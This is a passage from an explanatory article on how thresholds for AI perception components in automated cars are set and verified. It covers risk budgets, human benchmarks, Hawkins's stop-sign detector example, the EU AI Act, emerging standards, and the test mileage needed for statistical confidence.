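Liao and colleagues also found that a system outcome can improve while a component score gets worse. They retrained SparseDrive, a model that covers everything from detection to planning, to give more weight to the parts of objects nearest the car. Its collision rate fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, but its NDS also fell, from 52.4 to 51.5. A team that selected models by NDS would have rejected the version with fewer collisions. The test used recorded drives, so it could not show how other road users would have reacted.

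In another of their tests, the size of an improvement depended on the measure. Adding roadside sensors to a car's laser scanner raised average precision from 57.0 to 67.5 for objects visible from the car. The score rose only from 55.1 to 55.8 under a measure that penalises placing objects too far from the car. The combined sensors found objects better but tended to place them slightly too far away.

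In *MoDitector*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) directly tested the link between components and systems by adding errors to one component at a time. They used 100 simulated scenarios that the car had previously completed normally, and repeated each experiment three times. When they shifted the predicted paths of other road users by up to 0.1 m, about 1% of runs failed. The failure rate rose to 17% with shifts of up to 0.5 m and 45% with shifts of up to 1 m. The system tolerated most small errors, but failures increased more than proportionally as the maximum shift grew.

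They also examined 363 collisions that two existing test methods had produced. Only 126 met their criteria for a failure caused by a single component. In the others, several components had typically made errors before the crash, so testing one component at a time could easily miss these combinations of errors.

Even testing the complete driving system leaves gaps. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) tested eight openly available autopilots and found that most behaved inconsistently. Passing a harder test did not guarantee passing an easier one. A team therefore can't assume that a car that stops for a pedestrian at 60 km/h will also stop at 40 km/h.

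Simulated results may also differ from those on a real road. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) distinguishes false confidence, when a simulator fails to expose a real failure, from false alarms, when it produces failures that do not occur in reality. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared three ways of testing against full real-world driving. Only mixed-reality tests, which combine a real vehicle with simulated elements, reproduced the real system's failures. A team that relies on simulation therefore needs to repeat some scenarios with a real vehicle, including some that the simulated car passed.

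## Where does the threshold for a performance indicator come from?

Detectors with better component scores tend to cause fewer collisions, but a team cannot tell from that correlation whether a score of 0.85 is enough or whether it needs 0.95. The team can start from the harm that people are prepared to accept and work out how often the component may fail. It can also measure how well human drivers perform, adopt the level of an existing system, or keep improving the component until further improvement costs too much. These approaches can produce very different thresholds for the same detector.

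### A share of an acceptable risk

Suppose a carmaker accepts at most one crash from a missed stop sign in 100 million miles. Its cars pass 50 stop signs per 1,000 miles, or 5 million in 100 million miles, and one missed sign in 100 leads to a crash. The cars may then miss at most 100 of the 5 million signs, or one in 50,000.

This approach ties the threshold to injuries, and a reviewer can dispute each step. But an error in any step carries through to the threshold. If one missed sign in ten leads to a crash, perhaps because the cars drive mostly in busy towns, the threshold becomes one in 500,000. Nobody can precisely measure the fraction of missed signs that lead to crashes before the cars are on the road. Someone also has to decide whether one crash in 100 million miles is acceptable, and how much of the car's total risk may come from stop signs.

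The threshold for each part also depends on the design. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which describes the development of BMW's first level 3 system, gives a simplified example with a camera, a laser scanner and a radar. The car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of the three sensors detect the person. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. After allowing for the limited sample, the engineers estimate their miss probabilities as 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. The car fails to brake if two or more sensors miss the pedestrian:

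p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

The car therefore misses about one pedestrian in 91,000, although each sensor alone misses one in several hundred. So the sensors can have much looser thresholds than the car, but only if they fail independently. If fog blinded two sensors at once in one of every 10,000 encounters, the car would miss about one pedestrian in 9,000.

### What a human can see

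With a human benchmark, engineers do not have to work out an acceptable level of risk from first principles, because people already share the road with human drivers. The benchmark is also easy to explain to the public. 人民网's *水平不能低于“老司机”？* (2026), an article on the *People's Daily* website, presents the global regulation of June 2026 as a question of whether automated cars must be at least as good as an "old driver", a Chinese expression for an experienced driver.

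The main difficulty is deciding which human the phrase refers to. An alert, experienced driver sets a much stricter standard than the average of all drivers, which includes tired and drunk ones. Comparing overall driving performance also doesn't give a threshold for a single component, such as stop sign detection, because a person who overlooks a stop sign may still slow down when the road ahead looks like a junction.

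Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, developed a human benchmark that covers only image recognition. They hold that if a change to an image does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the AI component's decision either. They scored the size of each change from 0 to 1. A change scores 0 if people cannot see it or if it improves the picture. Otherwise, its score is 1 minus a standard measure of how much visual information remains.

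Hu and colleagues tested eight kinds of change that could make a vision system fail dangerously: frost, brightness, contrast, blur, noise, image compression and two kinds of colour change. About 2,000 people, recruited through an online marketplace for small tasks, saw each picture for 0.2 seconds and decided whether it showed a car. Each kind of change had 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures. Five people judged each picture, and nobody saw two versions of the same one. This produced 80,000 answers for ImageNet photographs. Hu and colleagues then sorted the pairs by the size of the change and used a statistical test to find the point at which people's performance fell significantly.

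For frost, people's accuracy held up to a change of 0.84, and their answers remained consistent up to 0.91. This gave two requirements for an AI component:

- Its accuracy must not fall when frost changes the picture by up to 0.84.
- The share of answers that stay the same must not fall when frost changes the picture by up to 0.91.

On CIFAR-10's small, blurry images, both limits for frost were 0.61, so a team cannot simply copy the limits from one camera to another with different image quality.

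None of the 13 image classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, though accuracy dropped only slightly on the ImageNet photographs. With frost, the accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from 99.57% to 99.07%, and that of the best network from 99.74% to 99.54%. The drops were larger on CIFAR-10, at 1.9 to 5.3 percentage points.

The rule for passing was also very strict. A network's average shortfall from its accuracy on the original pictures, plus 1.645 standard deviations, had to be zero or less. With noise, ResNet-50's shortfall averaged 0.45 points, with a standard deviation of 0.61 points. With that standard deviation, it could pass only if its average accuracy on noisy pictures was a full point higher than its 99.53% on the originals, which is more than 100%.

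A more basic limitation is that the human experiment determines only how much frost the component must tolerate. The required accuracy comes from the component's own results on unaltered pictures, so the team needs a separate threshold for accuracy in clear conditions, as with any test of a performance drop. The human limit may also be higher on the road, where a driver sees a sign grow larger over several seconds instead of seeing a photograph for 0.2 seconds.

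### An existing system, or as far as reasonably practicable

A carmaker replacing a traffic-sign detector that has a good safety record can require the new one to miss no more signs than the old one on the same images. The carmaker knows this level is achievable and has seen its consequences on real roads. The EU AI Act has a similar standard. According to the European Commission's *Recital 74*, the accuracy and robustness of high-risk systems should be in line with the "generally acknowledged state of the art".

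However, the best available detector may still be too dangerous for the job. If every supplier's detector misses signs in snow, a detector that misses them can still match the state of the art. A safety record also applies only to a particular combination of detector, car and driver. A miss rate that was safe when a driver supervised the car can be unsafe when the driver is watching a film. Because AI improves quickly, a threshold that a team copies from the best system at the start of a three-year project may also be outdated by the time the car goes on sale.

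The fourth approach, well known from British safety law, is to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable. The team has to keep making improvements until the next one would cost grossly more than the harm it would prevent. In the first example, a car passes 7,500 stop signs in a lifetime of 150,000 miles. If it misses one in 50,000 and one miss in 100 causes a crash, it causes an average of 0.0015 such crashes. A second camera that halves the misses would prevent 0.00075 crashes per car. At $40, the camera costs about $53,000 per crash prevented, which is cheap if these crashes often injure people. At $400, it costs about $530,000 per crash prevented, and the decision is harder.

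The carmaker may therefore have to fit the $40 camera even though its detector already meets the risk budget. This is the principle's advantage over a fixed threshold, which lets a team stop improving the system as soon as it passes. But the team can't write a number into the requirements at the start, because it must examine its options before it knows what is practicable. The result also depends on the monetary value the team assigns to an injury, and a company with poor technology could argue that every improvement is too expensive. Safety engineers therefore usually combine this principle with an upper limit on risk that applies whatever the cost.

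### From missed signs to a score of 0.90

Hawkins shows how a team could derive the thresholds for a stop-sign detector. The vehicle's engineers first decide how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, though Hawkins gives no figure. They then calculate the permitted probability of missing any one sign from that limit and the number of signs the car is likely to pass in that distance.

Because the camera films each sign in many frames, the engineers also decide how many detections the car's decision software needs and how far from the sign it needs them. The distance depends on the car's top speed and its braking on a bad road. Hawkins arrives at these requirements:

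| Applies to | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Missed signs | The component detects stop signs on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres |
| False signs | A limit on detections where there is no stop sign, with a figure of 99% per frame |
| Position | The AI system places each stop sign within 1.2 metres of its true position |
| Performance of the trained model | Mean average precision of at least 0.90 |
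| Robustness of the trained model | The same score across a list of weather, lighting and sign conditions |

The requirement on false signs is that the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame" where none exists. This needs rewording because, taken literally, it would allow false detections in 99% of frames without a stop sign. Hawkins presumably means that at least 99% of these frames must be free of false detections. At ten frames a second, that would still allow an average of 360 false detections an hour, so the car must not brake because of a detection in a single frame.

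Mean average precision combines a detector's precision, the share of its reports that are correct, with its recall, the share of real signs that it finds. The detector gives each report a confidence score, and the car ignores reports that score below a cutoff chosen by engineers. Lowering the cutoff usually increases recall but reduces precision. Average precision is the area under the curve that shows precision at each level of recall, and mean average precision is the mean of those areas over all types of object.

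A detection counts as correct only if the box the detector draws around the sign overlaps the true box enough. Intersection over union (IoU) measures this overlap as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A common minimum is 0.5.

The list of conditions for the robustness requirement is:

| Condition | Levels |
|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
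| Glare angle | None, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
| Part of the sign hidden | None, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | None, minor, severe |

These levels produce 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. Hawkins requires data for every viable combination, and his example data set has about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign from German roads. Even if these images were spread evenly, each combination would have only about 30, less than one for each type of sign. Some combinations may not occur in reality, but the team would still need many artificial images. In Hawkins's example, the team uses artificial images to make up for a shortage of images showing heavy rain.

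The team trains many candidate networks and selects the one that best balances missed and false signs. People not involved in development then assemble a separate set of images to verify it. Because fog is particularly difficult for the car's camera, the team adds increasing amounts of artificial haze and tests the network with DeepCert, a method that combines testing with formal proof. The selected network still scores at least 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5.

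### Can a detector score 0.90 and still fail?

Suppose a detector never reports a false sign but finds only 90% of the real ones, counting each frame separately. Its precision is 1 at every level of recall up to 0.9, so its average precision is 0.90. It passes the requirement for the trained model and fails the 95% requirement that this score is supposed to support. A second detector can have the opposite result if it finds more signs but also reports some false ones:

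| | Recall | Precision at every cutoff | Average precision | Meets 0.90? | Meets 95%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First detector | 90% | 100% | 0.90 | Yes | No |
| Second detector | 96% | 93% | 0.89 | No | Yes |

Average precision cannot be higher than the greatest recall the detector reaches at any cutoff. A score of at least 0.95 would therefore prove that the detector can find 95% of the signs in the test images at some cutoff, but a score of 0.90 does not. Even a score of 0.95 would not be enough for the car, which uses only one cutoff. If engineers set that cutoff high to avoid false detections, the detector may find far fewer signs.

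A high mean score can also hide a failure on one type of sign. A detector that was perfect on 42 types of sign but never recognised a stop sign would score 42/43, or about 0.98, when averaged over all 43 types. Hawkins avoids this by applying the requirement specifically to stop signs.

The score is also weak evidence for the position requirement. Suppose a stop sign 0.75 metres wide is 80 metres away and appears about 9.4 pixels wide in the image. If the car estimates distance from the size of the box, a box one pixel too narrow places the sign almost 10 metres too far away. If the box is also one pixel too short, its IoU is still about 0.80, so the detection counts as correct. Keeping the distance error within 1.2 metres would require an IoU of about 0.97. A car that gets the distance from a laser scanner or a map could tolerate a less accurate box.

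Hawkins notes that the team has to justify the step from 0.90 to the other requirements and, in particular, calculate distances from the video images. His example doesn't include this calculation. The more direct solution is to measure recall, false detections and position error separately, at the cutoff the car will use. Mean average precision would still be useful for choosing between candidate networks.

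### Ten misses in a row

How many signs a car misses under the 95% requirement depends on whether the detector's errors are correlated across frames. If errors in different frames are independent, the probability of missing a sign in ten consecutive frames is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in 10 trillion. If the detector either finds a sign in every frame or misses it in every frame, the probability is 5%.

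Most detectors will be somewhere between these extremes. Suppose the detector misses a share c of all signs in every frame, perhaps because snow covers them, and misses the others independently with probability q. Then:

P(ten misses in a row) = c + (1 − c) × q¹⁰

In the following table, q is always set so that the detector finds signs in exactly 95% of frames. The last column assumes 50 stop signs per 1,000 miles and counts a sign as missed if the detector fails in all ten frames.

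| Signs missed in every frame | Probability of ten misses in a row | Missed signs per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10 trillion | Practically none |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.05 |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 0.5 |
| 5% | 1 in 20 | 2.5 |

If even one sign in 1,000 is impossible to detect, a run of ten misses is about 10 billion times as likely as it would be if frames were independent. Engineers should not assume independence, because snow, faded paint, a branch in front of the sign or dirt on the lens usually lasts much longer than ten frames. Two detectors can both meet the 95% requirement even though one misses practically no signs and the other misses 2.5 per 1,000 miles. Meeting the requirement therefore does not show that the car stays within the permitted number of misses the engineers started from.

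It also gives every frame within 80 metres equal weight. At 72 km/h, a car that brakes comfortably at 3 m/s² needs 67 metres to stop, so it must recognise the sign within the first 13 metres. It covers these in about 0.7 seconds, or six frames at ten frames a second. If an approach produces 100 frames, many of them while the car is slowing down or waiting at the line, the detector could miss the first five every time and still meet the requirement. At 60 mph, the car would need about 120 metres to stop, so even a detection at 80 metres would be too late for comfortable braking.

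Setting a requirement for each approach to a sign would solve both problems. For example, the car could be allowed to miss at most one sign in 50,000, counting a sign as missed if the decision software does not receive enough detections in time for a comfortable stop. This limit would follow directly from the risk budget, but testing it takes far more data than testing a 95% rate per frame.

### Does haze level 0.5 cover "high" fog?

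The robustness requirement includes high fog, but the test measures haze on a different scale. Hawkins does not specify which haze level corresponds to low, medium or high fog, so a score of 0.90 at haze level 0.5 cannot show that the detector meets the requirement.

A simple physical model gives an idea of the possible gap. In fog, the contrast of an object decreases exponentially with distance. If visibility V is the distance at which only 5% of the contrast remains, the share lost at distance d is approximately:

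h = 1 − e^(−3d/V)

Suppose that haze level 0.5 means that an object has lost half its contrast. The results for different levels of visibility are then:

| Visibility | Haze level for a sign 80 m away | Distance at which haze reaches 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 0.38 | 116 m |
| 200 m | 0.70 | 46 m |
| 100 m | 0.91 | 23 m |
| 50 m | 0.99 | 12 m |

If "high" fog means a visibility of 100 metres, the test result covers signs up to 23 metres away, but the requirement is 80 metres. Braking at 3 m/s², a car can stop within 23 metres only from about 42 km/h or less. Uniform haze across an image also cannot exactly reproduce real fog, which hides distant objects more than close ones.

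Hawkins also wants the detector to be at least as good as a competent human driver at spotting stop signs in fog. But the test compares the network with the score of 0.90, and the example includes no measurements of human drivers. Most people can probably recognise a large red sign that has lost half its contrast, so the human limit could be well above 0.5. A team could measure this limit with an experiment like Hu and colleagues', using foggy pictures of stop signs.

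Hawkins mentions that if verification shows the detector can't cope with dense fog, the vehicle's engineers can change the requirement so that the car drives itself only up to a certain level of fog.

### Who divides up the risk?

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* objects that PAS 8800 assumes someone has already broken down the vehicle's acceptable risk into targets for the AI component. The gap between misses per 1,000 miles and a score for the network illustrates this objection. According to the paper, ISO 21448 recommends such a breakdown for level 3 and above but is vague about how to do it.

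The problem is smaller in cars with a supervising driver. If a lane-keeping system can steer only with limited force, the driver can probably correct its gentle errors. In the framework's example, engineers accept one lane-keeping failure per 1,000 hours and can check this rate by driving the complete car. They may not need a separate error rate for the neural network.

At level 3, the car cannot rely on the driver in the same way, so every part that detects or reacts to danger has to be much more reliable. BMW identified hazardous scenarios, estimated how often they occur and how often each part fails in them, and simulated the combined effect many times. Engineers can then see which component's error rate affects the risk most and tighten that threshold first. The framework supported the approval of a system that drives at up to 60 km/h in motorway traffic jams, so at least one carmaker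 has managed to derive component thresholds from the overall risk for a narrow ODD.

PAS 8800's defenders can reasonably reply that a specification for AI systems should leave vehicle risk to the vehicle standards. This division is sensible as long as one of those standards explains the breakdown. If none does, the objection holds, and the team in the stop-sign example has a precise threshold for the network but cannot tell how many signs the car will miss.

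A new international project is meant to address this gap. The broadcaster CRI reported in *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (September 2026) that China would lead the development of an international standard for AI safety in vehicles for the first time. A Chinese and an American expert group jointly lead the project, and specialists from Germany, France, Japan and other countries are taking part. Li Bo, a senior researcher at China's institute for automotive standards, said that the failure rate in automated driving must not exceed one incident per 10,000 operating hours. Engineers would divide this figure among the AI subsystems for different scenarios.

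The project has just started, and the figure comes from Li's description, not from a published draft. The announcement gives no publication date and does not define "incident". If each of 4,488 robotaxis drove ten hours a day, one incident per 10,000 hours would mean four or five incidents a day across the fleet. This might be acceptable if most incidents were unnecessary stops, but not if they were crashes with injuries.

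The figure is far stricter than a 95% detection rate per frame when applied to stop signs. At an average of 30 mph, a car covers 300,000 miles in 10,000 hours and passes 15,000 stop signs, again assuming 50 per 1,000 miles. If stop-sign detection receives a tenth of the budget and every missed sign counts as an incident, the car may miss at most one sign in 150,000. If the detector's errors all fall on the same 5% of signs, so that it misses them completely, the car misses 750 signs in 10,000 hours, 7,500 times the permitted number.

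Dividing the budget among scenarios requires deciding how much more risk passengers should accept in some scenarios than in others. If it rains for 10% of the operating time, a car could average one incident per 10,000 hours with a rate of 0.5 in dry weather and 5.5 in rain, which is 11 times the risk. Adding a limit for each scenario would prevent engineers from using good results in easy conditions to compensate for dangerous ones.

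After the UN forum adopted the global regulation in June, China's industry ministry said that national standards would add more detailed technical requirements for levels 3 and 4, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). The ministry released a mandatory standard in August, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that manufacturers will have to run simulation, field and road tests, but mentions no maximum failure rate.

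### Declared metrics in the EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems in the European Union to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle, but it sets no minimum score. Providers must instead declare the accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. The Commission must also encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

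The wording of Article 15 of the EU AI Act combines several ways of setting a threshold. "Appropriate" allows a risk budget, and Recital 74 refers to the state of the art. The article also requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Read literally, this is stricter than reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable, because it does not mention cost. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

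Providers do not yet have to comply with Article 15. In 2026, the EU postponed the high-risk rules, as the Commission had proposed, through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, the article now applies from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Its requirements, like those of Article 14 on human oversight, apply to cars only through vehicle approval law.

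One reason for the delay was a lack of harmonised standards. A provider that follows such a standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only one of the standards, which covers quality management.

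The standard most relevant to Article 15, prEN 18229-2 on accuracy and robustness, is still a draft. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* dates the draft edition January 2027. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists a separate part on accuracy, prEN 18229-4. Both parts are meant for AI systems in any sector, so they are unlikely to set a miss rate for stop signs or tumours.

Disclosure can still help a buyer, who can reject a product with a poor score or hold the provider to its declaration. But providers can choose test conditions that favour their product. One provider could declare a mean average precision of 0.95 from tests in clear weather, while another declares 0.90 from tests that include fog, and the second detector could be better. To make the scores comparable, each provider would also have to declare its test images, confidence cutoff, minimum IoU and range of test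 conditions.

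## How much evidence shows that a threshold has been met?

How much evidence a declared score provides also depends on the number of tests behind it. A detector that finds 19 of 20 stop signs and one that finds 19,000 of 20,000 both score 95%. At 95% confidence, the first result shows only that the detector finds at least 78% of signs, while the second shows that it finds at least 94.7%. Detecting rare failures requires much larger tests, because a small test will probably not include any, even if the system is unsafe.

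### Zero failures in 30,000 hours

Suppose a system fails at random at a constant rate of r failures per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is:

P(no failures) = e^(−rT)

Suppose a team wants at most a 5% chance that a system that fails too often will pass a test by luck. If the system fails at a constant rate of r per hour, its chance of running for T hours without a failure is e^(−rT), which equals 0.05 when T = 2.996/r. About 3/r failure-free hours therefore support, with 95% confidence, the claim that the failure rate is below r. The same rule works for separate trials, such as approaches to a stop sign.

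For Li Bo's limit of one incident per 10,000 operating hours, the team needs about 30,000 hours without an incident. A hundred cars that each drive ten hours a day can finish this in 30 days. Every failure makes the test longer:

| Failures during the test | Hours needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 78,000 |

The 95% confidence level means that a system exactly at the limit would pass the test one time in 20. It is not the probability that a system which has passed is good enough, which also depends on what the team knew before the test.

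Systems that meet the limit often fail such a test. A system that fails half as often as the limit allows has only a 22% chance of running 30,000 hours without a failure, and one that fails a tenth as often has a 74% chance. The team could instead plan a test of 47,000 hours and allow one failure, which raises the 74% chance to 92%. But the team has to choose the plan in advance. If it starts with the shorter test and extends it only after a failure, a system exactly at the limit passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

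To show that the system meets the stop-sign requirement of at most one miss in 50,000 approaches, the team needs 150,000 approaches without a miss. At 50 signs per 1,000 miles, that takes 3 million miles of driving. The team needs only 59 independent frames without a miss to show that the system meets the requirement to detect signs in 95% of frames.

### Hundreds of millions of miles

In a report for the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied this reasoning to road deaths. If R is the probability of driving one mile without a failure, the number of failure-free miles needed for confidence C is:

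n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so R is 99.9999989%. For 95% confidence, n is 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances for injuries and crashes, and for two more demanding claims:

| What the test should show with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
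| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

With the mileage in the last row, a fleet that really is 20% better would have an 80% chance of proving it. A fleet that is only 5% better would need 215 billion miles to prove that its death rate is lower.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving alone before releasing a car. Fleets have grown since then, and at the same pace Waymo's 4,488 cars would cover 275 million miles in about 102 days, but they would still take more than 11 years to cover 11 billion.

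The human benchmark is also less certain than the calculation assumes. People do not report every crash, and the American traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. If a fleet takes ten years to match the benchmark, human drivers may have improved in the meantime.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND's model and similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo for using the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The 275 million mile figure does not depend on that distribution, but the last row of the table does. For a fleet with 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, the formula behind that row gives 177 million miles. That cannot be right, because even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million. An exact calculation gives about 580 million miles, with up to two deaths allowed.

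### Why machine learning weakens the calculation

The 3/r rule assumes that failures are independent, that the test conditions match real use, and that the system does not change.

A network that misses a snow-covered sign in one frame will probably miss it in the next frame, and again the next day. Suppose a team tests 10,000 frames from 100 approaches to stop signs and finds no misses. If the frames were independent, this would support a miss rate below 0.03%. If all 100 frames of an approach succeed or fail together, the team has only 100 trials, which support a rate below 3%. For cases in between, statisticians use an effective number of trials:

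effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of frames, m is the number of frames per approach, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between frames from the same approach. With a correlation of 0.5, the 10,000 frames provide about as much evidence as 198 independent ones. Results from cars that run the same software are not independent either.

Test conditions rarely match real use exactly. Suppose 300 of the 30,000 failure-free hours were in snow, but customers will drive in snow 5% of the time. Those 300 hours support only the claim that failures in snow occur at most once per 100 hours. Failures in snow could therefore occur as often as once per 2,000 hours of overall driving, which is five times the permitted rate. The team cannot assume that good results in dry weather carry over to snow, because a network may respond quite differently to it. No choice of test conditions can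 represent rare events that nobody has yet encountered.

The third assumption fails whenever engineers retrain the network, because the failure-free hours were recorded with the old weights. A team that releases a new network every month and relies only on direct testing needs another 30,000 failure-free hours each month.

### Testing where failures are likely

A team can reduce the hours of testing needed by testing mainly in conditions that cause failures. Suppose the system fails only when the sun is low, which happens during 1% of driving. Then 300 failure-free hours with a low sun support a limit of one failure per 100 such hours, or one per 10,000 hours of all driving. The original test needed 100 times as many hours.

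The saving assumes that the sun is low during 1% of driving and that the system fails only then. If the sun is low during 3% of driving, the same test supports only a claim of one failure per 3,300 hours. If the system also fails in tunnels, tests with a low sun will not reveal it.

Simulation can help with the second assumption by covering many other conditions cheaply, but only for failures that the simulator can reproduce. Suppose a simulator is accurate for everything except glare. If the system runs for a million simulated hours without a failure, engineers can put an upper limit of about three per million hours on all other kinds of failure combined. The overall limit is 100 per million hours, so glare may cause up to 97. To rule out a higher rate through ordinary driving, the team would need about 31,000 real hours, slightly more than it needed without a simulator. If the sun is low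 for 1% of ordinary driving time, the team could drive only during those periods and need about 310 hours. The simulator is useful here because engineers can concentrate their real tests on what it cannot reproduce, provided they know what that is.

### Trust in a simulator

Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reported on 5 November 2026 that ISO had issued a specification for judging simulators, ISO/PAS 34506:2026. The specification covers how well the simulation environment performs, how its makers developed it, and how engineers use it. How engineers use it matters because a simulator that is accurate for motorway traffic may be unsuitable for simulating pedestrians at night.

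The specification supports the global regulations adopted in June, which require manufacturers to combine virtual, track and road tests and to show that their test environments are credible. It gives manufacturers and approval authorities a common method for this, but does not replace the regulations' requirements.

Showing that a simulator is credible takes real tests as well. Suppose engineers run 300 scenarios both in the simulator and with a real car, and the simulator predicts the right outcome every time. By the 3/r rule, this supports a simulator error rate below 1%, which may be good enough for comparing two designs. But if the car is allowed to fail in at most one scenario in 10,000, the simulator's error rate could be up to 100 times the failure rate the team wants to measure. The team then needs further evidence that the simulator does not miss failures, such as tests of each sensor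 model or simulator runs that reproduce failures already seen on the road.

### Prior evidence and separate parts

Bayesian methods combine new test results with what a team already knew. Suppose engineers judge an earlier system's record to be worth 20,000 failure-free hours of testing the new one. With a standard exponential prior, they need only 10,000 more failure-free hours to reach a 95% probability that the failure rate is below one per 10,000 hours.

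If the earlier system turns out to be irrelevant, perhaps because the new one uses a different network, the remaining 10,000 hours support the claim with only 63% confidence. A reviewer should therefore ask why the team credited 20,000 hours from the earlier system. Crediting half of those hours would be more cautious, and would double the new testing required to 20,000 hours.

Another approach is to divide the claim into parts. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* uses the term "Approval Trap" for the huge amount of testing a team needs if it builds a car first and then measures its failure rate only on the road. In BMW's example with three sensors, 1,000 encounters were enough to estimate that the car misses about one pedestrian in 91,000. According to the paper, testing only the complete car would take about 100 times as many encounters to reach the same estimate.

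This reduction depends on the sensors failing independently, which the 1,000 encounters cannot establish. Even if no two sensors failed together in those encounters, the data would support only an upper limit of about one joint failure in 333 encounters. BMW's engineers assumed independence because a camera, a laser scanner and a radar work in different ways, but their full framework also analyses dependent performance separately.

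### Bounds from learning theory

Learning theory offers a way to limit a network's errors on new inputs without testing it on them. The European aviation safety agency, EASA, and the company Daedalean examined this idea in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (2020) as possible evidence for certifying neural networks in aircraft. One of the simplest bounds, at 95% confidence, is:

true error ≤ training error + √((ln H + ln 20) / 2n)

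H is the number of different functions the network could have learned, and n is the number of training images. A small network with a million weights of 8 bits each has up to 2^8,000,000 possible settings. With 52,000 training images, about as many as in Hawkins's example, the square root is 7.3. The bound therefore limits the error rate to at most 730 percentage points above the training error, which is useless. Reducing the gap to one point would take about 28 billion images.

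Separate test images make the calculation much easier because the network is already complete when the team tests it. H is therefore 1, and 15,000 images are enough for a gap of one percentage point. That gap is still 500 times the permitted miss rate of one sign in 50,000, although more refined bounds can be much tighter. Both calculations assume that the images are independent and come from the same distribution as those on the road.

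### Results that look better than they are

Even with enough data, a team can be too confident that a network meets a threshold if it tests many candidates. Suppose it tests 20 networks on the same images, each with a true miss rate exactly at the limit and a 5% chance of passing by luck. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%. In practice the chance is lower, because networks tested on the same images tend to make similar errors, but it is still well above 5%.

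Something similar happens if a team repeatedly tests a network, looks at its errors and retrains it, using the same test images each time. The network may improve on those images but not on others. The safest remedy is to choose a network using one set of images and verify it on another that the developers have never seen. The team can also set a stricter standard for each candidate. With 20 candidates, doubling the number of failure-free trials required of each, from about 3/r to about 6/r, keeps the overall chance of a lucky pass below 5%.

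A test can also provide strong evidence about pedestrians overall but weak evidence about a subgroup. Suppose a detector finds all 6,000 pedestrians in a test, including 60 in wheelchairs. The result supports a miss rate below one in 2,000 for pedestrians in general, but only below one in 20 for those in wheelchairs. To support one in 2,000 for wheelchair users too, the detector would have to find all 6,000 in a test of 6,000 wheelchair users.

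Finally, an indicator can stop being useful once engineers optimise for it. Suppose a detector misses 4% of signs in test images with artificial haze and 5% of signs in real fog. The engineers then add thousands of images with the same artificial haze to the training data. The first figure falls to 1%, but the second stays at 5%, so the car is no safer in fog. During operation, a team could reduce its count of hard-braking events by making the car brake gently even when it should brake hard. Measurements that developers do not use for training or tuning, such as the miss rate in real fog, would reveal such problems.

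### Indicators that can refute a claim

Tests before release leave so much uncertain that a team has to keep checking its claims on the road. It can do this with safety performance indicators (SPIs), which are metrics with thresholds that each test a specific claim in the safety case. If an SPI breaches its threshold, the team can no longer rely on that claim. A key performance indicator (KPI) tracks progress towards a goal, and a worse value does not necessarily mean that the car is unsafe. Philip Koopman has argued for this distinction, and UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products that he helped to write, includes SPIs.

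Suppose a safety case includes the claim that the cars miss at most one stop sign in 50,000. The fleet passes 200,000 stop signs a week, so it should average no more than four misses a week. Engineers compare the cars' detections with a map of known signs, and people check every mismatch. One week, they confirm 12 misses. If the claim were true and misses were independent, the probability of 12 or more in a week would be about one in 1,100.

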